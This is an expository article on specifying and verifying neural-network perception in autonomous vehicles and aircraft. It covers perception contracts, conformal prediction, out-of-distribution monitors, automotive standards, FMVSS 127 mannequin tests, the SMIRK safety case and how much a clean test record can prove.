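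CLIP has over a hundred million parameters, far too many for a proof over all of pixel space. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training a map from the inner values of the network under test to those of CLIP, so that the verifier can work with inner values instead of pictures. A rule could then require that whenever the network answers "truck", the picture fits "metallic" better than "furry". They demonstrated the method on an image classifier. Like a characteriser, the map starts from the tested network's own inner values, so it can't restore what the network has already discarded.

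The words are also less exact than they look. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. It might likewise classify a van with "pedestrian" written on its side as a pedestrian. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reported that models of this kind often do no better than chance on captions about what a picture lacks. An engineer can avoid the negation problem by using the model only for "pedestrian" and putting the "not" in the logical formula.

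### Who checks the network that does the specifying?

One objection to all these methods is that they only move the problem to g. If nobody can specify what a stop sign looks like, nobody can prove that g recognises stop signs. A third network to check g would need a fourth to check it, and so on.

How much this matters depends on which mistakes g makes. If g detects a stop sign where there is none, the formula requires unnecessary braking, so the proof will probably fail. If g misses a real sign, the formula requires nothing of f for that picture. A successful proof therefore shows that g also misses every stop sign that f misses. This is useful to know if g is good, even though g has no specification.

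*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* recommends training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. This is a good way to expose faults in f. If their errors were independent and g missed 1% of signs, g would recognise 99% of the signs that f misses, and each of those would be a counterexample.

Independent errors are hard to achieve, because pictures that are difficult for one network tend to be difficult for every network. Suppose 2% of the pictures with a sign are dark or foggy, and each of two networks misses half of these and none of the others. Each network then misses 1% overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the sign in 0.01% of the pictures. If the errors are independent only among the difficult pictures, both miss it in 0.5%, which is 50 times as many. The five detectors that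 Mahin and colleagues tested on real bad weather all did much worse at night. Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

The paper also proposes that a regulator, or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV, could issue a reference network. This would end the regress by agreement, much as a dataset's labelling rules settle whether a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian. Every manufacturer would face the same test, and a mistake found in the reference would need correcting only once. But until someone found the mistake, every car could share it. Manufacturers could also pass the test by training f to imitate the reference, including its mistakes.

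A more modest option is to accept that g has no specification and measure how well it works. If g recognises all the signs in 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, it misses fewer than about 0.1% of signs from that source, with 95% confidence. Given the proof, the same limit applies to f. For a single network the proof doesn't improve this limit, because the engineer could have obtained it by testing f directly on those pictures. The proof becomes useful when f is retrained, because the new version needs only a new proof, whereas testing one version after another on the same pictures gradually turns them into training data.

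For this to work, g must be accurate enough to trust and small enough to verify, but the specification networks researchers have verified so far are tiny. If g is also fast enough to run in the car, a simpler option is to make the car brake whenever either network's output indicates that it should. The car then satisfies the stop-sign formula by design, without any proof about f, and its safety depends on how many signs both networks miss.

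## Can a system be proved safe without describing its images?

Instead of specifying what a camera network should do, an engineer can state a rule for the whole car, such as "do not hit anyone". Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, take this approach with an automatic emergency brake:

always, if the car is moving, then dist(car, obstacle) > Δ

Here Δ is a minimum safe distance. A car can meet the rule only under some assumptions about its surroundings. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 10 metres per second, however good its camera is. The engineer has to assume that nobody does this, or make the car drive more slowly past parked vans.

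A proof of the rule still depends on the network's output. Large systems also have to be verified part by part, which is hard when one part has no specification. The rule can narrow the search for images on which an error would matter, but Seshia and colleagues say that the constraints derived from it are not a specification for the network.

### A contract between the network and the brakes

A perception contract supplies the missing link. It is a relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the state ŝ that the network estimates. The simplest contract limits the error to a fixed amount, but M can also allow larger errors in some states than in others. The safety argument then has two parts:

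- *Conformance:* in every permitted state and environment, the network's estimate satisfies M.
- *Correctness:* the rest of the system stays safe as long as every estimate satisfies M, even if each one is the worst that M allows.

Correctness involves only positions, speeds and the controller's code, so engineers can prove it with established tools. They test conformance on data by comparing the network's estimates with true states from a simulator or extra sensors.

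A network verifier cannot replace these comparisons because a perception contract is not an input-output property of the network, as Mitra and colleagues stress. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, who introduced the term in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), suggest testing conformance on images gathered in the field and on synthetic images of rare events.

For the car above, let d be the true distance to a pedestrian and d̂ the network's estimate, and suppose the contract is d̂ ≤ d + 2. The car has to start braking by the time d is 18.75 metres, when the contract limits d̂ to at most 20.75 metres. A car that brakes when the estimate falls to 20.75 metres therefore stops in time, ignoring reaction time. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between pictures, so the threshold has to rise to 22.25 metres. The proof holds for a network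 of any size that meets the contract.

This contract limits only overestimates, because an underestimate just makes the car brake early. A network that always reported a person zero metres ahead would satisfy it, and the car would never move. A useful contract also has to limit underestimates and false alarms.

### The pedestrian who has no distance estimate

The contract compares two numbers, but when the network misses a pedestrian there is no d̂ to compare with d. If the contract applies only to the pedestrians that the network reports, a network that never reports anyone satisfies it perfectly. The contract must therefore cover detection too:

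for every pedestrian in the car's path with d ≤ 20.25, the network reports a pedestrian with d̂ ≤ d + 2

The 20.25 metres are the stopping distance plus the 1.5 metres the car travels between pictures. If the car releases the brakes whenever the pedestrian disappears from the network's report, the condition has to hold in every picture until the car stops, which takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 pictures.

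Such misses do occur. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* includes a simulated scene in bad weather in which the detector does not find the vehicle ahead. Some methods assume that such misses don't happen. For example, Mitra and colleagues describe a method for training controllers on camera images that assumes the detector locates every safety-relevant object to within a distance ε.

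The extended contract is still a precise statement about the world, and no one has managed to write an equally precise one about the pixels. But someone has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, and the evidence that the network meets the contract has to include people it has trouble detecting. Most published case studies avoid these problems because they concern lanes, crop rows and runways, which the engineers know are there.

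### Lanes and crop rows

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, tried an early version of the method on a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell they computed a set of estimates that would never increase the car's deviation from the middle of the lane. They then used CBMC, a verifier for C programs, to prove the controller's code safe for every estimate in these sets.

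In some cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the safe set. Scores were lowest in cells where the car was already in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, because almost any error there makes the deviation grow. Those low scores indicate little danger. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating a high score as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and lighting evenly and do not know how often each occurs on real roads.

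Astorga and colleagues allowed contracts with more complicated shapes, which a program learns as decision trees. A solver looks for an estimate that the contract allows but that would make the car unsafe, and the program revises the contract until the solver finds none. Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples, and Astorga and colleagues accepted those contracts while acknowledging that they had not strictly proved them safe. The program learned the lane-keeping contracts from 24,144 simulated pictures taken by day and at dawn.

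In some of these pictures, the car was at the edge of the road and facing away from the middle, and the network's estimates were often wrong enough to lead it off the road. A contract for such a region excludes those estimates. The contract is correct, but the network does not conform to it, so the contract cannot show whether this car is safe.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives and 400 new runs of the crop-row robot. They counted how often a contract accepted an estimate that was safe to act on or rejected one that was not:

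| System | Regions with only safe training pictures | Regions with some unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Crop-row robot | 100% | 99.49% |

These figures are for the more detailed of two kinds of contract. They do not measure conformance, because the score also improves when a contract correctly rejects a dangerous estimate, even though the car is then in danger.

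Checking the contract during test drives can expose faults that don't show in the car's behavior. In one picture, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road and misjudged which lane the car was in. At low speed the car would have stayed within its safety limits, so a tester watching only the car would not have noticed the error. The estimate still violated the contract because it would have been unsafe at higher speeds.

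### Finding out which light is safe for landing

Contracts can also help engineers choose an operational design domain instead of guessing one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun, and their program worked as follows:

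1. Start with the whole range of light and sun angles, and build a contract that contains at least a chosen share of the network's estimates.
2. Compute every path that the aircraft could follow under that contract.
3. If some path leaves the permitted corridor, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeat.

If every path from some group of starting positions leaves the corridor, the program reports a counterexample instead. For one set of starting positions, it found a safe range of conditions after 12 rounds. The team applied the same method to a racing drone in a photorealistic simulator, varying fog and light:

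| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates the contract had to contain | 90% | 70% |
| Share it contained | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe test runs within the chosen conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe test runs outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Whether landing was safe depended on the combination of ambient light and sun angle. With nearly normal ambient light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angle in dimmer surroundings, the sunlight made up for the lack of ambient light and the network worked well. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle would have excluded good conditions or included bad ones.

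The proof for the landing assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but 7.6% of the sampled estimates did not. In the 30 test landings, the share was lower (410 of 30,000), but that is still an average of about 14 estimates per landing. Unless a few landings produced most of them, the proof's assumption was false in most of these runs. All 30 landings stayed in the corridor, probably because the controller can recover from an occasional bad estimate, but the proof did not guarantee that they would. The gap is much wider for the drone, at 72.4%.

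Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method makes sense only if the data seen in use follow the same distribution as the data used to build the contract. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and Sayan Mitra, the first author of the survey, worked on all three of these studies.

### Errors as probabilities

A network that is right 92% of the time suits a probabilistic proof better. Engineers can start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that turn these frequencies into probabilities in a model of the whole system. A probabilistic model checker then computes, for example, the chance that a taxiing aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. Some versions use confidence intervals instead of single values to account for the limited number of test images. For object detectors, one variant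 uses a separate matrix for each range of distances.

This handles missed pedestrians directly, since "nobody" is one of the possible answers. But the result depends on how the misses are spread. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 5% of pictures. If the model draws a new answer at random for every picture, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the network always misses the same people, such as those in dark clothes, it misses one person in 20 in all ten pictures. Mitra and colleagues note that many of the methods they survey treat each picture separately, and the researchers leave sequences of pictures to future work. The confusion matrix also has to come from pictures that represent the conditions of use, because confidence intervals do not correct for unrepresentative pictures.

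Pacti, a tool for calculating with contracts, works in the opposite direction. Given the requirement on the whole system and a contract for the controller, it computes what the perception component must achieve. The engineer can set a minimum probability of success, which allows the network some dangerous errors if they are rare enough.

### Conformal prediction and the next drive

Several groups now use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. In its basic form for a vehicle:

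1. Run the system N times with its true state recorded, and note the largest estimation error in each run.
2. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted failure probability α, take the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − α, the largest error in the next run is at most this value. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the value is the 95th smallest error. The engineer can then prove the rest of the system safe for all errors up to that value. The method needs no description of the images and no formula for the distribution of errors, but high confidence requires a lot of data. An α of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs, and an α of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

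The limit depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run and the recorded ones were equally likely to come in any order. A first drive in snow after 999 dry ones does not meet this assumption. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the assumption about whole runs and notes that the guarantee holds on average over runs, not for a particular state or path. For example, if one drive in ten takes place at night, a 95% guarantee can hold even when errors always stay within the limit by day but exceed it on half of the night drives.

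A single limit for all states is often too cautious, because pictures blur at high speed and some positions are harder to judge than others. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions with separate limits and use a search algorithm to choose the boundaries. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar instead of a camera. In both cases, the computed range of possible paths was much smaller than with limits that vary only over time. Their guarantee assumes that starting states and perception errors each come from an unknown distribution that is the same for all runs.

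Other work tries to allow for differences between the training data and the conditions in use. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper about predicting how other road users will move, warns that guarantees based on training data may fail when conditions differ, and builds in a margin for such differences. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that some earlier methods of this kind need exact knowledge of the set of distributions that might occur. Those methods still require an engineer to choose a set that covers everything the camera will deliver, though it is a set of distributions instead of images. An engineer who cannot describe the operating images is unlikely to know that set.

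In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure whether a probabilistic model built from data in one environment still fits in a new one. They first use the model to prove a limit on the chance of failure. They then collect runs in the new environment and compute the probability that the new system lies within the old model. The result combines two figures, for example a 90% probability that the chance of a safe run is at least 95%. If the new environment is very different, the first figure falls while the second stays the same. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting one, but the method requires new runs with known true states, and they tested it only on an artificial navigation task and Mountain Car.

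### Checking a contract without the ground truth

The car cannot check the contract while driving, although an alarm for estimates that break it would be useful. Evaluating M(s, ŝ) requires the true state s, which the car needs the network to estimate.

One solution is to write a condition on the network's estimates alone. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this automatically for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The method first confirms that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception. It then allows any estimate in any state and computes the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use this assumption to derive requirements for training and testing the network. The method also computes a version that mentions only estimates, which a monitor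 can check during taxiing.

Such a monitor can work for taxiing because the estimates determine the steering commands, which, together with the starting position, limit where the aircraft can be. A pedestrian's position does not depend on the car's commands in this way, so an unbroken series of "nobody" reports is equally consistent with an empty road and with a person the network keeps missing.

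The car can also use the contract in reverse, by computing all the true states that the contract allows for a given estimate. With the contract d̂ ≤ d + 2, an estimate of 22 metres means that the pedestrian is at least 20 metres away, so the car can act as if the distance were exactly 20. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies this idea to simulated cruise control, learning the sets of possible states from data and acting on the most dangerous state in each set. Of 45 scenarios that had ended unsafely, the correction made 33 safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The paper suggests that the other 12 failed because the learned sets did not always contain the true state.

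Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried a similar method on a real quadcopter with a camera. Their network turns each estimate of the landing pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. A motion-capture system supplied the true positions for training and testing, and fewer than 0.2% of the test cases fell outside their regions. The quadcopter landed safely only with this correction. But the camera takes 60 pictures a second, so an error rate of 0.2% would mean one wrong region about every eight seconds. The figure also holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

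Using the contract to infer the possible states from the network's report does not solve the problem of missed detections. The states compatible with the report "nobody" include the empty road and every scene in which the network can miss someone. If it can miss a person 15 metres ahead, a car that always acts on the most dangerous possibility has to brake whenever the network reports "nobody". To avoid this, the engineer needs a contract that rules out misses at short range, or a second sensor that does not fail in the same scenes.

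### Recognising unfamiliar images

A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the data the contract is based on. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Cheng and colleagues built one such monitor from the ranges of neuron values. Mitra and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining such detectors with probabilistic models of perception so that a system could qualify its guarantee in new situations.

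Resemblance to the training data is hard to measure. One method is to train a model to estimate how probable each picture is, then reject the improbable ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this can fail. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath later proved, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar pictures matter. The engineer therefore has to make assumptions about the pictures outside the data as well as those inside it.

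Even a monitor that detected every unfamiliar picture would miss some of the network's wrong answers. A person in dark clothes on an unlit road may change only a few pixels by one or two brightness levels. The picture then looks like thousands of ordinary pictures of empty roads at night, so the monitor accepts it and the network reports no pedestrian. The monitor may also reject a picture of a pedestrian in an unusual costume, even though the network detects them easily. At ten pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one picture in a thousand interrupts the drive every 100 seconds on average. Raising the threshold for rejection reduces the interruptions but lets more unfamiliar pictures through.

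## What do engineers and regulators require when no definition exists?

Almost all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic emergency braking, although nobody can define the camera images that should trigger it. Engineers and regulators have to accept other evidence, mostly written operating conditions, requirements on training data, tests with mannequins and failure counts.

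### A standard that assumes a specification

ISO 26262, the car-safety standard that Spanfelner and colleagues examined in 2012, arranges development in the shape of a V. Engineers work down the left side, breaking the vehicle's requirements into requirements for each part and finally for each software unit. They then work up the right side, checking each unit, then each part, then the whole vehicle against the requirements at the same level.

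Spanfelner and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification for every unit. For code that controls the brakes, an assessor can trace each function back to a requirement, and from there to the accident it should prevent. For a pedestrian detector, the most detailed requirement is "recognise pedestrians". Training does not supply the missing specification. Salay and colleagues do not count training as verification, because a trained network fits its training set by construction, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

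Salay and Czarnecki would adapt the standard by replacing a learned unit's complete specification with two documents. One sets requirements on the data. The other is a partial specification, a formal constraint that every input and output must satisfy, such as their height limit for pedestrians. Engineers can use the constraint to select data and a type of model, to penalise violations during training, to verify the finished network, and to check its outputs on the road. For errors that the constraint does not catch, Salay and colleagues want fault tolerance. For example, a system could run two recognisers with different designs and training sets and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible mistake, although this would not reveal mistakes that both make.

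### What newer documents ask manufacturers to write down

ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common format for operational design domains. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The manufacturer must state which values of each the system accepts. Anyone with a rain gauge can then check a condition such as "rain up to 2.5 millimetres per hour". People must still judge which conditions matter, and a list of roads and weather could easily omit reflective clothing.

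ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with systems that work exactly as designed and are still dangerous, such as a working camera that low sun blinds. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the process from an earlier draft:

1. Engineers identify the risks and the conditions that could trigger them.
2. If a risk is unacceptable, they change the design.
3. They test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about.
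4. They look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, and add any they find to the known ones.
5. They estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazard that is still unknown.

The manufacturer must write down the known hazards, the criteria for accepting a risk, and the amount of testing. It is a matter of judgement whether the remaining risk is small enough and when to stop searching for more hazards. Such a search might have turned up pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a case the designers of the Uber test vehicle had not considered.

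ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to write requirements for their data sets, analyse how gaps or labelling errors could cause harm, and argue that their evidence is sufficient. An assessor can check whether the data includes a listed case, such as children at 50 metres in rain, but cannot check whether the list of cases is complete.

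In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. In the guidance, EASA asks applicants to state the range of each operating parameter, show that the data is complete and representative, and provide a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. Such a bound normally holds only if the new data comes from the same source as the training data, and for large networks it is often too loose to be useful. Someone must also judge whether the applicant has listed the right parameters.

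No step in any of these four documents converts the stated operating conditions into a set of images.

### A mannequin in place of a definition

A regulator can avoid defining a pedestrian by specifying a test. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, did this in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians. The pedestrian is an adult or child mannequin with moving legs, built to published measurements. The main tests are:

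| What the mannequin does | Light | Speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | Day and dark | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult runs across from the left | Day | 10–60 km/h |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | Day | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult stands in the lane | Day and dark | 10–55 km/h |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | Day and dark | 10–65 km/h |

"Day" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" at most 0.2 lux. The dark tests are run separately with dipped and full headlights. The car passes if it does not touch the mannequin. Because a car that braked for everything would also pass, two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars, and must not brake hard for either.

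A test engineer can measure every term in this specification, and the rule applies equally to learned and conventional detectors. But its coverage is narrow. The tests take place without rain or fog, and the mannequin wears no reflective strips, even though two of the three cars in the IIHS tests never slowed down for clothing that had them. The rule also contains a broader duty to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The test procedure can check this duty to real people only with mannequins.

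Even a test specification can contain mistakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian.

The rule gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to meet the standard. An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a plan to move the deadline to 2031. Despite its title, the extension is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

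The agency's reason is that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report on the proposal, mentions truck drivers whose brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass. So a specification by test can be useful before anyone has to meet it, because it shows where current systems fall short even in dry weather with a standard mannequin.

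### A complete safety case for a simulated car

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers rarely publish theirs, but Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation.

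SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters then uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. This is supposed to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. If the image also passes some simple checks, such as that the pedestrian is on the ground, the car brakes.

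The stated domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for the data. For example, the pictures must include distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. They decided who counts as a pedestrian by looking through the simulator's catalogue of human figures, which offered six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male road worker. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scenarios. The training pictures used three of the adults, the developers' own tests used two others, and the final verification used a woman in business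 clothes, the boy and the road worker.

The verification set had 208,884 pictures. The results, with and without the autoencoder, were:

| Requirement | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 pictures within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-picture sequences contain two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

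The network alone produced too many false detections, and the autoencoder brought them below the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement. However, their requirements document sets a stricter limit for the last row than the results table does, allowing only 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss. The complete system meets the table's limit but not the stricter one.

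The autoencoder also added 2,762 missed pedestrians, and the averages don't show that 2,546 of them were pictures of the road worker. All the added misses were within 50 metres. If the three figures appear equally often at that range, the system misses the road worker in about 8% of pictures, which is above the 7% limit. This is probably because nobody in the training pictures wore work clothes, so the check for unfamiliar pictures treated the worker as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues did check children separately, because they had identified them as the most difficult group, and found that the system met the limits for them.

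They then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that stood in for other objects.

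The SMIRK safety case is valuable mainly because it is public, so anyone can recalculate the miss rate for the road worker. It also shows how much work a safety case takes even for an ideal road. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they point out that little in their images varies except the clouds. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody puts it there, so the network saw hardly any examples of things that are not pedestrians. They consider it an open question how to write requirements for such examples in simulated data.

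### If a person can see it

Engineers can also use people as the standard without defining what people see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that any change to an image that does not affect people must not affect the network either. Making this precise means measuring how much an image has changed and how much change people tolerate.

They measure change on a scale from 0 to 1, using existing formulas that predict how people rate image quality. A change that people cannot see, or one that improves the picture, scores 0. This suits human vision better than measuring the largest difference in any pixel, since a picture can become much brighter and still be easy to recognise.

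About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then answered whether the picture showed a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, using 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

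They then looked for the amount of change at which people's performance dropped by more than chance would explain. For frost on ordinary photographs, accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, and people kept giving the same answer as for the original up to 0.91. This yields two requirements on a network:

- Its accuracy on pictures with frost up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Its answers must stay the same for frost up to 0.91 as often as they do for barely changed pictures.

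The second can be tested without labels, because it compares the network only with itself.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, gave the right answer for 99.6% of the original photographs and 99.1% of those with frost. The task had only two possible answers, which makes high scores easier to reach than in most recognition tasks.

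The requirement covers far larger changes than most local robustness proofs, and it has a justification that a pixel bound lacks. It would also identify the right kind of fault in the cars that failed to slow for reflective strips, since those strips help human drivers. But it applies to average performance, which Hu and colleagues check by sampling, so a network can meet it and still fail on particular pictures. It is also relative to the network's own performance, so in one of their illustrations, a network that recognises one picture in three both before and after a change in brightness satisfies the accuracy requirement. An engineer therefore has to add a minimum accuracy.

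The human limits also depend on the experiment. On a set of small, blurry photographs, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61, so each kind of picture needs its own limits. A driver usually has longer than 200 milliseconds to look, and recognising cars is a different task from recognising pedestrians. The requirement does not apply where people fail, as they often do when a pedestrian wears dark clothes at night, even though a car with better sensors might see the person.

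### What a clean test record proves

All these methods end in testing, so it matters how much a successful test can prove. Suppose a network fails on each picture with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, we rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

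because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

With 300,000 pictures and no failures, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per picture. That sounds reassuring, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. The test therefore still allows

36,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.36 failures per hour

or about one every three hours. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million hours, the network would have to process about 108 billion independent pictures without a mistake, which is three million hours of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation for whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

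### Why the real limit is weaker

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, but successive pictures from one camera are almost identical. Suppose the 300,000 pictures come from 3,000 ten-second clips, and the network either handles all of a clip or fails on all of it. The test then contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is 1 in 1,000 per clip.

The pedestrian images in SMIRK's verification set come from 1,848 scenarios but show only three different figures. If failures depend mainly on a pedestrian's appearance, the set amounts to only three independent trials. Even if the figures were a random sample of pedestrians, which they are not, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

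The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. If 1% of the 300,000 pictures show night scenes, the limit for night driving is based on only 3,000 pictures, which makes it 1 in 1,000 per picture, or 36 failures in an hour. If the test included no snow, there is no limit for snow. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting a separate requirement for each condition, but only for conditions they have listed.

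### One missed picture is not yet an accident

The 0.36 failures per hour would cause fewer than 0.36 collisions per hour, because a failure on one picture usually does little harm. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres between pictures, so if the network misses a pedestrian in one picture and detects them in the next, the car brakes about 2 metres late. Most missed pedestrians are not in the car's path, and the driver or another sensor may also react.

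How many misses become collisions depends on whether they come in runs. Within 80 metres, the complete SMIRK system missed pedestrians in about 1.9% of pictures. If those misses were independent, about 0.34% of five-picture sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, nearly seven times as high. A requirement on sequences, or a perception contract that covers every picture until the car stops, is therefore more relevant to collisions than an average over single pictures.

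The design of the rest of the system matters too. Once SMIRK's autoencoder rejects an object, the system ignores that object, whatever later pictures show. Borg and colleagues could adopt this rule because their road never has more than one object on it. But under this rule, a single wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for a pedestrian whom the network detects in every picture.
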